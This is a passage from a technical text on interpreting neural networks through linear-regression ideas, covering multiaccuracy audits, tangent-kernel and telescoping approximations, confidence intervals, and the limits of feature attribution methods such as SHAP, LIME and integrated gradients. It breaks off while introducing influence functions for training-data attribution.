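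Training may also never reach a stationary point. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) note in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* that network weights often oscillate indefinitely. With weight decay, some networks have no useful stationary point, according to *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022). This happens when rescaling a group of weights leaves every prediction unchanged, because shrinking the group then always lowers the penalty without affecting the fit. An analyst who needs residuals exactly orthogonal to the last-layer features can freeze the earlier layers and refit the last one by OLS.

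### Orthogonality on new data

This orthogonality concerns only the training data, and it is empty if the network interpolates them. Multiaccuracy is a similar condition for the whole population. A model is multiaccurate for a class of functions if every function c in the class satisfies

|E[c(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α,

where E is the average over the population and α is a small tolerance. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits the average error in that group. The limit is loose for small groups, since a tolerance of 0.01 allows an average error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population.

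*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) describes how to test and repair a finished model. The procedure fits an auditor, such as a ridge regression or a small decision tree, to predict the model's errors on fresh labelled data. If the auditor can predict them, the procedure uses its output to adjust the model's predictions, then repeats the audit with new data until no correlation above α remains. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the model's initial loss divided by α².

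The method was tested on a network that had learned to classify faces as male or female from more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The auditor did not receive the race or sex of the people in the photographs. Of the two sets of test faces, LFW+a was mostly male and white, like much of the training data, and PPB was balanced by sex and skin colour.

| Test faces | Original error | After audits | After retraining the last two layers |
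|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, all | 5.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| LFW+a, women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| PPB, all | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |

Kim and colleagues describe their method as doing no harm, meaning that the error in an audited group can at most triple, apart from a small tolerance. The error for men in the first set more than quadrupled, so "no harm" seems too strong a description. They also ran audits that used only the network's own last-layer features, and these lowered the overall error on PPB from 9.9 to 4.3 per cent. The features must therefore still have been related to the errors on new faces, whether or not they were related to the errors on the training data.

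Multiaccuracy alone does not make a model useful. Suppose a medical test is always right for younger people and worthless for older people, half of whom have the disease. A model gives every younger person a risk of 50 per cent and follows the test completely for older people. Among everyone who tests positive, the true rate is 75 per cent, and so is the average prediction. The errors also cancel for negative tests, yet the predictions contain no information about who is ill. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such failures can occur even when some function in the class is clearly correlated with the outcome, and shows that calibration removes the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the people with a predicted risk of 80 per cent have the disease. If a model is both calibrated and multiaccurate,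 rounding its predictions to yes or no does at least as well as the best function in the class.

Minimising squared error over the whole population can produce a stronger property, multicalibration, which combines the two conditions by requiring calibration within groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves this for the best network of a given size, for all but a few sizes. The groups are those that a smaller network can identify. If such a network could find a group with miscalibrated predictions, attaching it to the original would give a slightly larger network with lower error. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best network for the population, which nobody can guarantee with a finite sample. Similarly, repeated auditing removes the correlations completely only in the limit, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) points out that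 stopping after finitely many rounds leaves small ones behind.

### When a wide network stays close to its linearization

At a stationary point, the linear approximation describes only the immediate surroundings of the final parameters. Under some conditions one approximation covers all of training. It is taken at the random starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)′(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is a linear regression. Its features are the gradients at the start, and its coefficients are the changes in the parameters. Networks usually have more parameters than observations, so many changes fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent on the approximation finds the one closest to the start, which is the minimum-norm solution with J, taken at the start, in place of X:

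θ − θ₀ = J′(JJ′)⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀ holds the starting predictions. The matrix JJ′ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures the similarity of two cases by multiplying their gradients entry by entry and adding the products.

The approximation is good if the Jacobian hardly changes on the way to the solution. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) derive an explicit condition,

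L × d ≤ s/4.

Here d is the distance from the start to the minimum-norm solution, L is the most the Jacobian can change per unit of distance, and s is the Jacobian's smallest singular value. This value measures how strongly the parameters affect the combination of predictions that is hardest to change. If the condition holds, the network has an exact fit near that of the linear approximation. Under similar conditions, the two also make similar predictions for new cases throughout training.

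Width helps because each parameter has to move less. We can see this by widening the one-parameter model to

f(x) = x(θ₁² − θ₂² + θ₃² − θ₄² + …)/√N,

with an even number N of parameters that all start at 1, so that the first prediction is zero. To fit a single observation with x = 1 and y = 1, the parameters must move a total distance of 0.5, whatever N is. Each one moves by 0.5/√N, and its gradient changes by the same proportion. The change is 25 per cent for 4 parameters, 5 per cent for 100 and 0.5 per cent for 10,000. The condition of Misiakiewicz and Montanari holds here from N = 4.

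In this regime, often called lazy training, the trained network's prediction is its initial prediction plus a weighted sum of the differences between the training outcomes and the network's initial predictions of them. The weights depend on the inputs and the random initialization but not on the outcomes, so the third OLS guarantee carries over almost unchanged.

The linear interpretation holds because the network does not learn new features. Misiakiewicz and Montanari list functions that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs as a case where lazy training fails. An ordinary network can align its hidden units with the weights in that sum, but the linearized network's units keep their random initial directions. Zhao (2026) makes the same distinction in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writing that a theorem about lazy training may explain why very wide networks converge, but not how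 networks learn features. In practice the gradients generally change during training, so the approximation made at the start becomes inaccurate.

### The telescoping model

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) keep the linear approximation but renew it at every step of training. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* starts from the fact that a trained network's prediction equals its starting prediction plus all the changes made during training. Each change is approximately the gradient at that step times the change in the parameters, so that

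f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁)′(θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all T steps.

The model f(x) = θ²x illustrates the improvement. Suppose θ starts at 1 and gradient descent adds 0.01 × J′e at each step until θ reaches 1.183 and the slope, θ², is 1.4. A single approximation at the start gives a final slope of 1 + 2 × 0.183 = 1.366. Adding up the approximations for the separate steps gives 1.396. The remaining error is the sum of the squared parameter changes, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size.

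Jeffares and colleagues tested their model on a three-layer network trained on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. With small training steps, the model's predictions differed negligibly from the network's. Its error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single approximation made at the start of training. The single approximation's classification accuracy also differed substantially from the network's later in training. Adam and AdamW take larger steps, so they need a lower learning rate for the model to approximate the network well.

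The telescoping model uses the parameter path of a network that has already been trained, so it is not an alternative way to train one. It also requires the gradient for every training and test case at every training step. Jeffares and colleagues expect this to be too computationally demanding for extremely large networks without further approximation.

With squared-error loss, each update in the telescoping model is linear in the outcomes. Working backwards through the steps therefore gives

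f(x; θ_T) ≈ s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ + c(x),

where c(x) comes from the starting network. The weights sᵢ(x) correspond to a row of the hat matrix, but they are not fixed in advance, because the outcomes influence the path of the parameters and so the gradients. The step-shaped curves of additive models have the same property.

### Effective parameters

The weights also give a measure of how complex a model is when it predicts a particular set of cases. Its number of effective parameters is

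n × (average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over those cases).

On its own training data, OLS uses exactly p effective parameters, which is two for the line fitted to the four points. At x = 4, the line's weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their squares add up to 1.5, and multiplying by the number of points gives six effective parameters. At the mean, x = 1.5, the line uses only one. Under the Gauss-Markov assumptions, the variance of an OLS prediction is σ² times Σ sᵢ(x)², so noise in the outcomes affects the prediction more where the effective number of parameters is higher. For networks this variance formula is only approximate, because the weights depend on the outcomes.

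Jeffares and colleagues used this measure to study double descent, the rise and later fall of the error as a model grows. They trained networks with 1 to 5,000 hidden units to tell small pictures of cats from dogs. Once the networks were large enough to fit the 1,000 training images, adding units kept raising the number of effective parameters on these images but lowered it on test images. Despite having more parameters, the larger networks averaged more evenly over the training outcomes when they predicted new cases. The same gap between training and test data appeared in experiments on "grokking", where the test error keeps falling long after the network has fitted the training data. These are associations in a few small experiments, but the measure might help detect high test error because it can be calculated without the test outcomes.

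The telescoping model also has the same structure as boosted decision trees, except for the similarity measure. In a tree, a case's similarities to the training examples lie between zero and one and add up to one. A network's tangent kernel has no such limits, much as OLS weights grow outside the range of the data. On four tabular datasets, the trees were more accurate than the networks from the start. As the test sets contained more unusual cases, both the trees' lead and the size of the networks' kernel values grew.

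### Confidence intervals for a network's predictions

A confidence interval makes sense for the average outcome at a given x because, unlike a network's parameters, it has a unique true value. Meng and Li (2025) construct such an interval in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*. They train many networks on random subsamples of the data and average their predictions. For each observation, they compute the covariance, across networks, between the prediction at x and whether the subsample contains that observation. They then estimate the variance of the averaged prediction by summing the squared covariances and correcting for the limited number of networks.

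In large samples, their 95 per cent intervals contain the true average with 95 per cent probability for almost all x, under four main conditions:

1. The true function is smooth, or built up from smooth functions of a few variables each.
2. The networks have bounded outputs and few nonzero weights.
3. Each training run ends close to the lowest loss that the network could reach.
4. The subsamples are large enough to make the bias negligible but much smaller than the full dataset, and there are at least about as many networks as observations.

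The proof also needs technical assumptions about the bias and variance at each x. The second and third conditions are hard to check. Meng and Li enforce the second only roughly, through weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

The simulations use ten features, of which three matter, and 1,400 networks per dataset. When a dataset has 400 observations, each subsample has about 220. The table shows how often, across 300 repetitions and 80 test points, the intervals contained the true average, with the average interval length in brackets.

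| Method | Yes-or-no outcome, n = 400 | Yes-or-no outcome, n = 700 | Count, n = 400 | Count, n = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 94.6% (0.39) | 92.9% (0.26) | 94.3% (1.02) | 94.5% (0.72) |
| Subsampling, deeper network | 91.0% (0.41) | 91.4% (0.31) | 91.8% (0.86) | 93.4% (0.68) |
| Bootstrap | 95.4% (0.57) | 96.7% (0.40) | 95.3% (1.28) | 97.1% (1.03) |
| Bayesian neural network | 97.8% (0.68) | 65.7% (0.31) | 86.3% (1.55) | 73.2% (0.92) |

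The subsampling intervals are short, and they cover the true value close to 95 per cent of the time. Their coverage is lower with the deeper network because the predictions are biased, although the standard errors are still accurate. The ordinary bootstrap always reached 95 per cent coverage, but its intervals were a quarter to a half longer. It may be the safer choice when missing the true value would have serious consequences. Even an interval length of 0.39 is large for a probability. The coverage figures are averages over the test points, and coverage may be lower at individual points.

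Meng and Li then predicted readmission to intensive care for 2,632 patients at one hospital. Networks and random forests were equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.84, but the networks' intervals averaged 0.123 in length, compared with 0.225 for the forests. We can't tell which intervals are better, because nobody knows the patients' true probabilities of readmission.

*Estimation and inference for Deep Neuronal Networks* (Spokoiny, 2025) stays closer to classical least squares. It shows that a nonlinear estimate can behave almost like an OLS estimate, with an error that is a linear function of the noise plus a small remainder. The size of the remainder depends on an effective dimension. This dimension is p for OLS, but a penalty can make it far smaller than the number of parameters. For networks with one hidden layer, the theory gives approximately normal estimates whose errors shrink like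 1/√n. The theory requires a "warm start", meaning the search for the best parameters begins close to the solution. Without one, even the search for θ in the model θ²x can end at either of two values.

Computing an interval for a new outcome requires much weaker assumptions than computing one for an average, because conformal prediction works with any model. If the same data train the network and calibrate the intervals, training must also treat all cases alike, as *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) notes. Good coverage on average does not ensure a high probability that the particular interval computed from the data at hand covers enough new outcomes. *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) establishes this second guarantee in large samples for kernel regression, which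 averages nearby outcomes, but only conjectures it for networks.

### Why the gradient features are not readable

Writing a network as a regression on its gradients shows how its predictions combine the training outcomes, but does not explain the predictions in terms people can understand. In the network with one hidden unit, the columns of the Jacobian have simple descriptions, such as whether x is above 1.83 and by how much. The Jacobian of the network that told 3s from 5s has more than 50,000 columns. Each contains the derivative with respect to one weight, and few are likely to correspond to anything a person would recognise in a picture of a digit. A coefficient in this regression is the distance a weight moved during training, and does not measure the effect of an input.

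The columns also depend on arbitrary choices. In the network with one hidden unit, doubling w and b and halving a leaves every prediction the same but doubles the column for a and halves the columns for w and b. The tangent plane does not change, so neither do the orthogonality conditions, but the tangent kernel does. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore differ in which training examples are similar under their tangent kernels.

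## Attributing a nonlinear model's prediction to its input features

Explanations of a network's predictions usually score each input feature for its contribution to a single prediction. The best-known attribution methods reproduce the coefficients of a linear model, which is much of their appeal, but they often give conflicting scores on nonlinear models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

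### Four methods on a linear model

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the derivative of the prediction with respect to each feature at the input being explained. LIME draws random points near that input and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for them, usually with a ridge penalty. The regression coefficients are the attributions.

The other two methods compare the case with a baseline, such as a black image or the average training case. Integrated gradients follow the straight line from the baseline z to the case x, average the derivative along the way, and multiply by the distance:

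(xⱼ − zⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ between z and x.

SHAP adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a coalition among its members. It starts at the baseline and switches the features to their values in x one at a time. The attribution of a feature is the average change in the prediction when that feature switches, over all possible orders. With two features, the attribution of the first is

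½[f(x₁, z₂) − f(z₁, z₂)] + ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(z₁, x₂)].

In practice SHAP also averages over many baseline cases, usually drawn from the training data.

Suppose the model is linear, f(x) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ. The derivative with respect to feature j is bⱼ everywhere, so the gradient returns the coefficient. LIME does too if its regression has an intercept and no penalty. Switching feature j from its baseline value zⱼ to xⱼ changes the prediction by bⱼ(xⱼ − zⱼ), whatever values the other features have, so integrated gradients and SHAP both return this product. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) treats it as the canonical attribution for a linear model.

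The two-feature apartment model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Suppose the baseline is an apartment with one bathroom and 600 square feet, for which the model predicts $690,000. The invented apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet then gets an attribution of $700,000 for its bathrooms and $126,000 for its area. These add up to $826,000, the difference between the two predictions. If the baseline had four bathrooms, the attribution for bathrooms would be −$350,000, although the coefficient is still positive. A reader therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret the sign of an attribution.

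As in the sensor example, SHAP's scores depend on whether it accounts for correlations between features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. The results below concern the more common version, which ignores correlations.

### Completeness and linearity

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that satisfy two axioms. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. Linearity, as they define it, concerns additive models. It requires each feature to get the same attribution as if its own curve were the whole model. Together the axioms leave no freedom in an additive model, where feature j must get

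fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline.

SHAP satisfies both axioms, and integrated gradients do too if the model is smooth enough. The gradient and LIME are not complete, because their attributions are slopes, which need not add up to any particular total.

When features interact, completeness still fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how to divide it among the features. For the model 3x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and SHAP both give each feature a score of 1.5. They give the same scores for the additive model 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, in which each feature has its own effect. Butler and colleagues distinguish the two models by applying integrated gradients twice, which gives a score for every pair of features. The score for the pair x₁ and x₂ is 0.75 in the product model and zero in the additive model.

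### The same attribution for opposite slopes

With only one feature and a baseline of zero, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must be f(x) − f(0). Consider the model f(x) = x(3 − 2x), which rises until x = 0.75 and then falls:

| x | Prediction | Attribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | +1.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

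At x = 1 the feature has an attribution of +1, yet raising x to 1.1 would lower the prediction to 0.88. At x = 1.5 the attribution is zero, although the prediction is more sensitive to x there than at any other value in the table. The attribution correctly describes how the prediction differs from the one at zero, but not how it would change if the feature changed a little, which is what many users want to know.

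### The theorem about random guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this mismatch into a general theorem by treating the user as someone performing a statistical test. The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x, for instance that the prediction rises with feature j and that it falls. The only evidence is the attribution. A test is any rule that converts the attribution into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, for whichever model satisfying that hypothesis is hardest to judge. Its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, again for the hardest model. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

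specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets a sum of exactly 1.

Two models of a single feature show why. The first is f(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls by one per unit. Both predict 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so both give the feature an attribution of 1. A user might try to tell from this score whether the prediction is rising or falling at x = 1. If the user answers "rising" with probability q, the answer is right for the first model with probability q and for the second with probability 1 − q. The general proof likewise keeps whatever behaviour the user wants to detect near x and changes the model elsewhere until the average baseline prediction gives the desired attribution.

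This construction works only if some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x and the class of models is rich enough to match any chosen behaviour near x while being piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough neural networks with the common max(0, ·) units meet the second condition. Linear models don't, because they have the same slope everywhere. In a linear model, the user can recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline.

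The proof constructs additive models, so the theorem applies to additive models with flexible curves. Therefore, of linear regression's two structural guarantees, additivity and a constant slope, only the constant slope protects the attributions. Additivity still helps because the reader can look at a feature's whole curve instead of relying on one number.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is enough to answer the question for sufficiently small changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients fail even for these small changes because their scores depend on the model's behavior at the baseline. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, although later papers sometimes misstate the theorem as proving that the two cannot hold together.

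### Attributions on trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these curves if the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. With n = 2 and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the share is 31 per cent. But the proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero, which the statement omits. If the baseline is instead fixed at 0.9, the stated condition still holds, but the sign is wrong for fewer than 1 per cent of the curves.

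Their experiments use five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained the predictions for 20 test cases. They tested whether an attribution could show which way to move a feature to raise the prediction, and whether that feature mattered more than most. To find the correct answers, they moved the feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the model's predictions.

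SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, a smoothed version of the gradient, and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, all the methods performed close to chance.

The test for direction was unnecessarily harsh. It counted a high attribution as a sign that the prediction rises with the feature, whether the feature's value was above or below the baseline. Even a linear model would fail this test with the mean as the baseline, because a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative attribution whenever its value is below the mean. This may be why integrated gradients generally did worse with the mean as the baseline than with each feature's minimum, which no value can lie below. But integrated gradients did no better on the images, where the baseline was black and this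 objection does not apply.

LIME was also at a disadvantage, because the paper defined its regression with a strong penalty and no intercept. With those settings, LIME can get the sign of a coefficient wrong even when the model is linear. For the model x₁ − 0.5x₂ at the point (1, 1), it returns coefficients of 0.24 for x₁ and 0.10 for x₂.

### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the feature and look at the new prediction. For f(x) = x(3 − 2x) at x = 1, the predictions at 0.9 and 1.1 are 1.08 and 0.88, which settles the direction. They also analyse a test for whether a model responds to a feature at all. It tries n random values of the feature within a range of width δ. If the model's predictions change by at most L per unit, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a response of size ε with probability

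1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a probability of 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries.

The theorem does not rule out that trained networks share some regularity that makes their attributions more informative than those of the constructed models. Nor does it invalidate using SHAP for its intended purpose, explaining how a prediction came to differ from the average. It also applies only to features with a continuous range, or at least many values. In an additive model, the attribution of a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, with "no" as the baseline, is exactly its effect on the score.

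Interactions between features can make Shapley values misleading even when the features are yes-or-no. Bilodeau and colleagues mention an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Suppose applying criterion A alone lowers a result by 1, applying B alone does nothing, and applying both raises it by 1. The Shapley value of A is the average of its effect without B (−1) and its effect with B (+1), which is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both would lower the result by 1.

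### Rankings that change with retraining

Many users only want to know which features matter most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are interchangeable enough. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives it the higher attribution. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features. This property is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

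The result depends on the Rashomon property, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A class of models has this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, the first has the higher attribution in one model and the second has the higher attribution in another. For example, if two thermometers are in the same room, a model that relies mostly on the first will predict about as well as one that relies mostly on the second.

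A complete ranking has to place one thermometer above the other, say the first above the second. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model. But some model gives the second thermometer the higher attribution, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

OLS always gives the same coefficients for the same data, but new data can reverse their order by size. Suppose two standardized features have true coefficients of 1.2 and 1.0, with 100 observations and normal errors of variance one. OLS ranks them in the wrong order in 8 per cent of samples if they are uncorrelated and in 33 per cent if their correlation is 0.9. Retraining a nonlinear model can reverse its feature ranking even on the same data, because training usually involves random choices.

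Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how often this happens. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was in the less common order in more than 10 per cent of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest.

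The paper's introduction describes this result as a change in the most important feature, but the survey did not measure that. A dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs is counted even if only one pair is unstable, and chance alone can produce some unstable pairs. A pair that reverses in 5 per cent of models in the long run has a 7.5 per cent probability of exceeding the threshold in a set of 20. The authors call 68 per cent a lower bound because 20 models may miss unstable pairs, but with so many pairs per dataset, the figure could also be too high.

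The order in which correlated features are ranked is unstable only if the features are also similarly important. In a set of loan records, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never came close to changing because age mattered about three times as much. In a simulated lending system with five correlated and similarly important kinds of income, 43 per cent of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for the rejection from at least one of 25 equally trained models.

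### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy in *The Attribution Impossibility* is to train many models, average their attributions and report a tie where the remaining difference is too small to trust. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent. Let Δ be the average difference between two features' attributions and σ its standard deviation from one model to the next. Averaging over M models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M, so keeping the probability of a reversal below 5 per cent takes about

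M = 2.71σ²/Δ².

For the two most easily confused features in a breast-cancer dataset, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so telling them apart takes roughly 120 models. If two features are truly equal, no number of models can separate them, and a tie is the correct result.

The average SHAP values over the 25 models also may not explain why one particular model rejected an applicant, and the applicant may be entitled to that explanation. A lender could avoid this problem by basing decisions on the 25 models' average prediction, because for any applicant, the SHAP values of that prediction are the averages of the 25 models' SHAP values.

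Caraker and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. The short impossibility proof needs only the Rashomon property, but many of the more specific results depend on additional axioms about how models behave. One such result is that boosted trees exaggerate the importance of one correlated feature over another by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. Its proof assumes a formula for the number of times the trees split on each feature, and that attributions are proportional to those numbers. At a correlation of 0.9 the predicted factor is 5.3, but the measured ratios of splits were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The proof is correct, but its axioms describe real boosted trees poorly. The claims that averaging gives exact ties and that every method belongs to one of two families also depend on such axioms.

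### Attribution without completeness

One could drop completeness to avoid the problems it causes. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) first show how tightly the usual axioms constrain attributions. They assume completeness, zero scores for features the model ignores, and a stronger form of linearity, under which the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. Every method that satisfies these axioms returns the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in its attributions, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder.

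For a linear model the remainder is zero, so the attribution is the coefficient times the distance. For f(x) = x(3 − 2x) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0, the gradient times the distance is −1 and the remainder is +2, so the remainder makes the attribution positive. The axioms thus extend the linear rule to nearly linear models but give little guidance for others.

Their alternative keeps only linearity and the requirement that nearly identical models get nearly identical attributions. It starts with models that predict 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Any continuous model can be approximated by a weighted sum of these box models. Once the analyst chooses attributions for the box models, linearity determines those of every other model. Each attribution is then a weighted average, or more generally a weighted integral, of the model's predictions.

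One choice of weights returns the coefficients of a linear model. For x(3 − 2x) between 0 and 1, the same weights give 1.67, which is neither the slope at x = 1 nor the difference from the baseline. The framework also excludes the gradient, because nearly identical models can have very different gradients. For example, adding a tiny but very rapid ripple to a model hardly changes any prediction but can change the slope completely. An analyst who builds attribution from first principles therefore still has to make a choice, but makes it explicitly.

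Another choice of weights gives partial dependence, which is a curve rather than a single score. The analyst sets one feature to the same value in every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, show that for OLS the slope of this curve is exactly the feature's coefficient. Bootstrapped standard errors are also close to the usual ones.

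They then applied the same procedure to boosted trees, using 3,000 simulated observations from a linear relation:

| True coefficient | OLS (standard error) | Average slope for boosted trees (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.015 (0.013) | 0.624 (0.281) |
| −2 | −2.011 (0.013) | −1.545 (0.505) |
| 10 | 10.019 (0.013) | 8.681 (1.447) |
| 0 | 0.001 (0.013) | −0.013 (0.101) |

The trees' curves flatten at the ends of the range, which pulls the average slopes toward zero. The slopes' standard errors are 8 to 110 times as large as those from OLS. A flexible model estimates slopes less accurately than OLS when the true relationship is linear, but its curves can reveal a bend that OLS would not show.

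### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test of explanations that does not require knowing the correct one. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should allow someone to predict the model's output. They turn every explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves, and compare the result with the model's predictions for new cases. Partial dependence already consists of curves. For SHAP, they sort the training cases into 20 groups by a feature's value and average that feature's attributions within each group. For LIME, they first multiply each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean. They fit only the overall level.

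This use of SHAP does not contradict the theorem about random guessing, which concerns the attribution for a single case. For x(3 − 2x), the attribution at every x is f(x) itself, so plotting the attributions for many cases reproduces the curve, including where it falls. Collecting these attributions amounts to querying the model many times.

The study covered 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. SHAP's curves accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in the models' predictions, partial dependence for 70 per cent and LIME for 54 per cent. LIME scored low partly because its penalty makes the coefficients too small, and rescaling its curves with OLS raised its score to 76 per cent. As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, and every method then did worse than a constant prediction. Two established measures of explanation quality, which favour simple or sparse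 explanations, gave better scores to damaged explanations than to intact ones.

They also used the curves to predict the actual outcomes. For the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUC was as follows:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black-box models | 0.917 |
| Additive model with smooth curves, fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
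| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Curves from ALE, which adds up local changes in the prediction | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

The additive model did slightly better than any explanation of a black box, and even the linear model beat two of the four explanation methods. An analyst who plans to show people one curve per feature could therefore fit those curves directly. This would lower AUC by 0.017 on average, but the curves would be the model itself. These results are averages over a few benchmarks, and a dataset with strong interactions could give a very different result.

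Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation of a model. In their simulations with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than this sum, but on the real data, where features are correlated, it was better for 12 of the 13 datasets.

The product x₁x₂ shows how correlation can produce this advantage. If both features have mean zero, the partial dependence curves are flat and account for none of the variation. The SHAP curves are also flat if the features are independent. But if the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the SHAP curves are U-shaped and their sum accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, because x₂ is usually close to x₁, which makes the product close to x₁².

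A high score on this test therefore means that an explanation predicts the model's output well for cases like those in the data, but its curves may not show what happens when one feature changes alone. For example, when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, their product is 1. Changing only x₁ to −1 changes the product to −1, but the SHAP curve for x₁ has the same height at 1 and −1.

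## Tracing a prediction to the training examples behind it

Data attribution methods score each training example by how much the prediction would change if the model were trained without it. For OLS, the leave-one-out formula gives this change exactly from a single fit. For other models, the usual tool is the influence function, a derivative that matches the OLS formula except that it omits one factor.

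### From the exact formula to a derivative

Suppose the parameters θ minimise the total loss Σℓᵢ(θ), and an analyst lowers the weight of example k from 1 to 1 − ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of the total loss must equal ε times the gradient of example k's loss. The gradient of the total loss was zero at the old minimum. Near that point it changes by H times the movement of the parameters, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. For small ε, the parameters therefore move by

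ε H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ).

Setting ε to 1 gives an estimate of what happens if the analyst removes the example completely. The estimated change in any quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as a prediction or the loss on a test case, is

∇f′H⁻¹∇ℓₖ.

The last factor is the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian measures how easily the parameters move in that direction, and the first factor measures how much f changes when they do.

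With squared error, ∇ℓₖ is −2eₖxₖ and H is 2X′X, so the estimated change in the coefficients is −(X′X)⁻¹xₖeₖ. The exact change has the leave-one-out error eₖ/(1 − hₖₖ) in place of the residual eₖ. The influence function is therefore too small by a factor of one minus the leverage. For the four points, whose full fit has a slope of 1.2, the two calculations give:

| Point removed | Leverage | Slope by influence function | Slope by exact refit |
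|---|---|---|---|
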